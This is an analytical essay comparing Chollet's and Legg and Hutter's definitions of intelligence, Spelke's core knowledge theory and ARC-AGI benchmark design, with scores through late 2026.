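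The efficiency in Chollet's definition concerns information, meaning how much a system knew and was told before it reached the required skill. Gurevich also includes lower use of computing, but Chollet treats efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions to his measure. Legg and Hutter refuse to make computing efficiency part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument, but it does not count against Chollet's definition, because his formula has no term for computing power.

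Chollet's and Legg and Hutter's positions on simplicity also appear to conflict, but they are compatible. Chollet describes a program that learns from two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which fails on a new point at −0.1 whose label is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more information than the simplest successful behaviour contains. Legg and Hutter, however, apply Occam's razor to hypotheses about the environment, not to behaviour. An agent can favour simple hypotheses and still store data it has not yet needed, and AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits.

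*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes Chollet's definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's, whereas Chollet calls his "a very different perspective". The measures are similar in that both combine results from many tasks and use Kolmogorov complexity. But Legg and Hutter use complexity to weight each environment, while Chollet uses it to measure how much of a solution the system had to find for itself.

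### Is a single scale for all minds meaningful?

Chollet also objects to using a single absolute scale, as both Υ and Hernández-Orallo's Universal Psychometrics do. He calls universal intelligence a "conceptually unsound" goal, because intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks.

Chollet bases part of his case on the No Free Lunch theorem, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Any two optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally. Suppose a program has seen 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next digit. If every continuation is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no method of prediction beats any other. A learner can do better than chance only if some problems are more likely than others and its assumptions fit the more likely ones.

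The theorem does not refute Υ because, as Legg and Hutter point out, Υ does not weight all environments equally. Chollet also grants that the problems relevant to our universe are not uniformly distributed. Goldfeder and colleagues give a version of the argument based on resources, in which a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But the weights in Υ sum to at most 1, so a finite set of environments carries nearly all of the total weight, and an agent could concentrate its energy on those. The theorem does show that any overall score requires a choice of weights.

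Chollet's other evidence is that people are specialized. Besides having trouble finding longest routes, they struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers or plan more than a few years ahead. These failures show that humans would probably not score very high on a universal scale, but not that the scale is meaningless. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that a person's Υ might be lower than that of some learning algorithms. Anyone who calls human intelligence specialized is comparing it with a wider range of tasks, which a universal scale provides.

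Chollet's practical argument is better. Researchers have no access to the full range of possible tasks, and he thinks they can "meaningfully approach and assess" only the human-relevant ones at present. People would also have little interest in a system that excelled only at tasks unrelated to their own. These are good reasons to build a human-centred test now, but they do not make a universal definition unsound.

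Legg and Hutter reject human-centred measures for their own reasons. They want to compare systems as different as flies, dogs, robots and prediction algorithms. IQ is unsuitable because it ranks a person against a population, and the population of machines keeps changing. Even tests for animals can easily favour human senses. Rats, for example, learn some relationships far more easily by smell. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, rewards machines for imitating human weaknesses such as typing errors and slow arithmetic. In one such contest, a judge mistook a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

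These are strong objections to tests of human likeness, but Chollet does not require a machine to think or behave like a person. He uses human interests to choose the tasks, and accepts that a machine might generalize better than people do. *On the universal definition of intelligence* therefore goes too far in suggesting that, on his view, human behaviour might be the correct answer to every problem of intelligent behaviour. The objection about range is harder to answer, because a measure that covers only human tasks cannot measure abilities that no human has, such as those a bat uses to navigate by echo.

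Chollet's formula also does not depend on his preference for human tasks, because it works with any scope and any set of values. A researcher could take all computable environments as the scope, use Legg and Hutter's weights as the values, and still penalize each system for its priors and experience. The result would be a universal measure of efficiency, so the choice between human and universal tasks is independent of the choice between measuring performance and measuring learning.

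### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his job as an AI researcher at Meta, raised the same issue on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and argued that people are highly specialized and only imagine themselves to be general. He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

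Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealized computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

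Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, replied in February 2026 that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also criticized Chollet for a contradiction in terms, calling human intelligence "general" in a limited sense. That complaint is mostly about vocabulary. Chollet agrees with LeCun that humans are specialized, and with Hassabis that they can do far more than they evolved to do.

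Hassabis's theoretical argument is also of little use for comparing learners. A very slow learner could count as general in his sense, given unlimited time and data, but it would score low on Chollet's ratio. Its Υ would also be low if it missed most of the reward before working out how to earn it.

### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter describe Υ as objective and "in no way anthropocentric". This is doubtful, because the weights depend on the reference machine. Any machine can imitate another using a program of fixed length, so switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. But even ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight about a thousandfold. If another machine assigned 3 bits to the complex environment in the earlier example and 20 to the simple one, the specialist would score 0.125 and the learner about 0.0000005.

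Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Hutter later showed with Leike that the effect can be very large if any reference machine is allowed. They imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", the maximum reward forever. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it carries, say, 99.9% of the weight. Measured with this machine, AIXI, built for the original one, scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. A similar construction can bring any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. They conclude that Υ is "entirely subjective".

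These proofs use contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural, so they do not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank agents very differently. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal was to let universal machines simulate one another at random and see which turned up most often in the long run, but no stable long-run distribution exists. Another was to require a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

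The weights also depend on Occam's razor, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to it. Without that principle, the preference for simple environments is only a convention, much like Chollet's preference for tasks that people value, though Chollet states his openly.

Chollet's formula also depends on the choice of machine. Gurevich imagines a task whose generalization difficulty is 1 bit out of 100, or 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to every complexity, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001 out of 1,000,100, which is almost 1. Priors and experience are differences between complexities, so the extra million bits cancel out of their numerators but remain in their denominators. A fully preloaded system whose solution is 100 bits long should score about 0, but in this language it would score about 10,000. Gurevich's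 language is as contrived as Leike and Hutter's machines, and Chollet could specify a sensible one. Legg and Hutter could do the same, so the dependence on a machine gives no reason to prefer either formula.

### From formulas to tests

Nobody can calculate either score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Gurevich adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Chollet has much the same worry about developers who prepare for a known benchmark.

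To get a usable test, Legg and Hutter propose running an agent in a large random sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable substitute. One candidate is Leonid Levin's measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. Hernández-Orallo had already used it in the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles with calculated complexities. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two patterns. Every puzzle has one answer that is clearly simpler than the alternatives, which makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. People have taken the C-Test, and Legg and Hutter consider the results intuitively reasonable. In October 2026, *Artificiality's First Exam* proposed a new version that uses large language models as its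 reference.

Legg and Hutter mainly criticize the C-Test because the test-taker only observes and predicts, whereas success in the world also requires action. The same criticism applies to the original ARC, in which nothing the test-taker does changes the puzzle. In other respects the two tests have more in common than the formulas do, since in both the test-taker must find a hidden rule that explains a few examples. But the C-Test's designers calculated the difficulty of each puzzle, while an ARC score is the share of tasks solved, with no calculated value for GD, P or E.

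In principle, Chollet's formula can compare systems with very different priors, because it converts all prior knowledge into a single number. Chollet concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar enough.

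## Why does Chollet hold human-like priors fixed, and does core knowledge supply them?

For Chollet, a fixed set of priors is a practical substitute for measuring prior knowledge in full, not a requirement of his formula.

### The argument for a fixed baseline

Learning requires assumptions, so Chollet regards innate human priors as the source of people's ability to learn quickly, not as a limit on it. But priors can also replace learning, as they did in Deep Blue.

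Suppose, for example, that two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.3 for both. System A has priors of 0.1 and needs 0.5 of experience, while system B has priors of 0.6 and needs only 0.2. A has the higher score, 0.5 against 0.375, but a tester who could not measure the priors would rank B first because it needed less experience. If the priors were equal, the system that needed less experience would score higher, and the tester would not have to know how large the priors were.

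Chollet wants to compare machines with people as well as with one another. Any shared set of priors would work for comparing machines, but a comparison with people needs priors that people already have, because a developer can limit what a program knows but not what a person knows. Chollet chooses the knowledge people are born with, since learned knowledge differs between cultures. ARC Prize gives the example of a test in English, which would disadvantage both people who don't speak it and machines without extensive training on text.

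Chollet therefore argues that test designers should list every prior the test assumes, and avoid language, arrows, concepts such as "cat", and games that people may have practised. A machine that lacks some of the listed priors takes the test at a disadvantage, and he would exclude any machine that has additional ones.

### Which priors count

Chollet distinguishes three kinds of human priors. Sensorimotor priors include reflexes, such as a baby's grasp when something touches its palm. Meta-learning priors govern how people learn, and may include the assumption that events have causes or that the world is made of parts that contain smaller parts. Knowledge priors concern the outside world, including objects, space, number and the goals of other agents.

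Chollet controls only for knowledge priors. Reflexes matter only to someone building an artificial body. Meta-learning priors should stay uncontrolled because, in his words, "they *are* intelligence", and the test is meant to measure how a system turns experience into skill.

In a footnote, Chollet admits that the boundary between meta-learning and knowledge priors is subjective, since knowledge also helps people learn. The brain mechanisms for navigating in two dimensions could belong to either category. The priors term in his formula covers both categories, because it counts anything in the initial system that shortens the solution. It can therefore penalize a useful learning strategy that he says testers should leave alone. This inconsistency does not affect ARC scores, because nobody calculates the term.

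### Spelke and Kinzler's theory

In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that people start with a small number of separate systems and build new skills and beliefs on them. They reject the view, which they trace to John Locke, that the mind is a single flexible system that learns everything from experience. They also reject a view inspired by Darwin, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms.

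Chollet follows this argument closely and cites their paper. He adds parallels from AI, linking the view of the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs to Minsky, and the blank-slate view to a neural network that starts with random settings. He thinks both views of human intelligence are likely wrong.

Researchers recognize each core system at different ages and in different species by its characteristic limits. The object system represents objects as holding together, moving along unbroken paths and affecting one another only by contact. Infants do not apply these principles to sand piles or liquids. They can track about three objects at a time, and adults can track three or four. Some of these abilities appear in newborn babies and newly hatched chicks with no visual experience.

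In the agent system, infants expect agents to pursue goals by efficient means, but do not interpret the movements of inanimate objects this way. Chicks, rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees are also sensitive to what a predator or competitor can see.

The number system is approximate, and how well it tells two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Six-month-olds need a ratio of about 2.0, so they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. Adults need a ratio of 1.15 to 1.3, depending on the task. The Mundurukú, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers beyond three, compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults.

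The geometry system represents the distances, angles and left-right relations of surrounding surfaces. Young children who are disoriented in a room use its shape to reorient themselves, and under some conditions ignore an obvious landmark such as a coloured wall. Adults also rely mainly on the room's shape when a verbal or spatial task distracts them.

Spelke and Kinzler tentatively propose a fifth system, for recognizing social partners. In one experiment, two bilingual women spoke to six-month-olds, one in English and the other in Spanish. The infants, whose native language was English, later looked longer at the woman who had spoken English. The women swapped languages for half the infants, so the preference could not have come from the women's faces.

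### What ARC adds to core knowledge

ARC's priors have the same four headings as Spelke and Kinzler's systems, but the contents differ:

| Domain | Core knowledge | What ARC tasks use |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Cohesion, continuity and contact | Grouping cells by colour or position, ignoring noise, contact between shapes |
| Agents | Goals and efficient action | Sometimes, reading two grids as the start and end of a purposeful action |
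| Number | Approximate comparison, addition and subtraction | Counting, sorting and comparing quantities up to about 10 |
| Geometry | Layout of surrounding surfaces | Symmetry, rotation, scaling, inside and outside |
| Social partners | Proposed fifth system | Nothing |

The largest gap concerns number. Chollet says people have innate number representations "for small numbers", but Spelke and Kinzler describe the core number system as imprecise. Even adults' approximate number sense can't quite distinguish seven shapes from eight, a ratio of 1.14. A test-taker who needs to tell them apart has to count the shapes or pair them off one by one, and children have to learn to count.

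The differences over objects and geometry are less serious. Core knowledge of objects mostly concerns how they move, but nothing moves in an ARC grid. Its principles also do not include grouping by colour, though people hardly need schooling to see a patch of blue as one thing. The core geometry system sometimes fails with movable objects, and ARC tasks often involve rotating or reflecting small shapes. But Mundurukú people with little or no formal education can use geometric information in pictures, so at least part of this ability does not depend on school.

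Leaving out social partners makes sense for a grid puzzle, but it weakens Chollet's suggestion that a program built on ARC's priors would have a scope close to that of human cognition.

Adults also bring other learned knowledge to the tests. They know that the examples in a puzzle illustrate a rule and that the answer should follow it. Such knowledge matters even more in ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, which consists of small video games without instructions. The prompt for AI systems in *ARC-AGI-3* begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people received the same prompt. Anyone who has played video games will expect to control something on the screen and to face harder levels later.

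ARC-AGI-3 also changes the original list of priors, dropping number and adding gravity, momentum and bouncing. Spelke and colleagues found in 1992 that young infants expect objects to move continuously and not to pass through one another, but do not yet expect them to obey gravity or inertia. ARC Prize now describes core knowledge as either present at birth or acquired very early with minimal instruction. That wider description can include gravity, but it no longer requires the priors to be strictly innate. Chollet had already listed the uncertainty about innate knowledge, and about whether ARC captures it, among the test's weaknesses.

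### The dispute over innateness

The evidence that core knowledge is innate is stronger for some abilities than for others. Newly hatched chicks have had no chance to learn about objects by sight, but a six-month-old who distinguishes 8 dots from 16 could have learned to do so. In her 2022 book *What Babies Know*, Spelke extended the theory to six systems: objects, places, number, geometric forms, agents and social beings. The system for forms fits ARC's shapes better than the one for surrounding surfaces.

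The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a summary of the book with commentaries from other researchers. In one commentary, the psychologists Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler stressed that researchers can infer what babies know only from what they do, and recommended tasks that capture more of infants' behaviour. This matters because many of the experiments measure how long infants look at something. A longer look shows that an infant has noticed a difference, but researchers need other evidence to establish what kind of knowledge lies behind it.

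Work on neural networks also challenges the theory. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues trained networks to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. They showed the networks pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, such as a clip in which an object vanishes behind a screen. They treated a large prediction error as a sign of surprise, much as psychologists interpret a long look. Networks that made their predictions in a learned, abstract representation had larger errors on the impossible clips, and did better than chance even after training on only a week of video. Networks that predicted individual pixels performed close to chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge.

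Their result shows that a system can learn such expectations, but not that babies do. It cannot explain the chicks, which had seen nothing before the test. The difference between the two kinds of network also suggests that learning depended on a design choice, which Chollet could call a meta-learning prior. Earlier, in 2022, a DeepMind model called PLATO learned similar expectations from about 28 hours of video, but its designers had already divided each scene into objects for it, and versions without that division did much worse.

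Chollet's fairness argument does not depend on which side of this dispute is right, because a fair comparison requires test-takers to have the same knowledge when the test begins, regardless of when they acquired it. His priors term includes everything a system knows before it starts a task, so it covers an adult's learned ability to count as well as an infant's ability to track objects. The dispute matters more for his advice that developers should build core knowledge into general AI systems, because building it in is only one option if a network can learn it from video.

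### Pretrained models and the 2019 rule

Chollet's rule against testing machines with more extensive priors was meant to cover only knowledge relevant to the task. Read literally, it would exclude nearly all the leading models now tested on ARC, because their developers pretrain them on vast collections of text, code and images.

*ARC-AGI-3* restricts its official leaderboard to systems that have had no special preparation for the test, which it compares to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. ARC Prize had evidence that preparation could distort the results. Researchers at Duke University studied three of the games, then built a harness, software that manages a model's memory and tools. On a variant of another game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On a further game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness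 had supplied a strategy that worked for only some of the games.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a developer's customers. This rule covers the software around a model, but not what the model learned in training. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code numbers for the colours in an ARC-AGI-2 task, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. Developers can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over, so that it may have little left to work out during the test.

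ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder by keeping 110 of its 135 games private and deliberately different from the public ones. Its designers also compared games in pairs and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Even without special preparation, a model has learned much that is relevant, such as how to program and how search algorithms work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the model could run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the patrols. Human participants also had relevant knowledge, but much less of it. Comparing the model with a person off the street is therefore fair in terms of preparation but not priors. ARC Prize has replaced Chollet's condition of similar priors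 with a condition that nobody has trained for the test. This is a reasonable way to look for developer-aware generalization, but testers still have to account for priors.

### Efficiency and current scores

In ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a system needs to complete each level, compared with the median for people who completed it:

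level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human median is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. A cap limits the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. Reasoning steps that do not change the game do not count as actions.

This score is much closer to Chollet's definition than the scores in earlier versions, which counted solved tasks. Each action gives the player new information, so the number of actions is a rough measure of experience. Chollet and colleagues expected the score to allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. But it has no term for priors, and a model with prior knowledge of how similar games work will need fewer actions.

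When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By 20 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It did so under the Provider Adapter setup, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Under the Standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under that setup with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. ARC Prize uses the Standard setup to compare developers on equal terms. Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, who remember their reasoning between moves.

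| Version | Best AI score, late 2026 | Human results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | Average of 76% on public training tasks and 64% on public evaluation tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | Average of 75% among people who attempted each test item |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% with Provider Adapter, 81.2% with Standard | At least two people completed every game |

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* questions the 75% average human score on ARC-AGI-2 reported in the test's technical paper. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed each one. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, 145 of the 342 attempts ARC Prize recorded succeeded, or about 42%. An AI score of 100% represents more than typical human performance, because it requires completing every game about as efficiently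 as the people who succeeded.

With Provider Adapter, OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could complete the games, but acknowledges that Astra surpassed people on this measure. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas.

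These results show that the best models now need less experience than most people to master this kind of game. But the denominator of Chollet's ratio includes priors as well as experience, and the models have much larger priors, so they are not necessarily more intelligent by his definition.

Some small systems come closer to the conditions he set in 2019. CompressARC, a program from 2025, has no pretraining and learns only from the puzzle it is solving, yet it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, according to Faisal. Training from scratch rules out knowledge inherited from a large language model, though not extensive practice on similar puzzles. Both systems score far below the leading models, but their developers could give a much fuller account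 of each system's prior knowledge.
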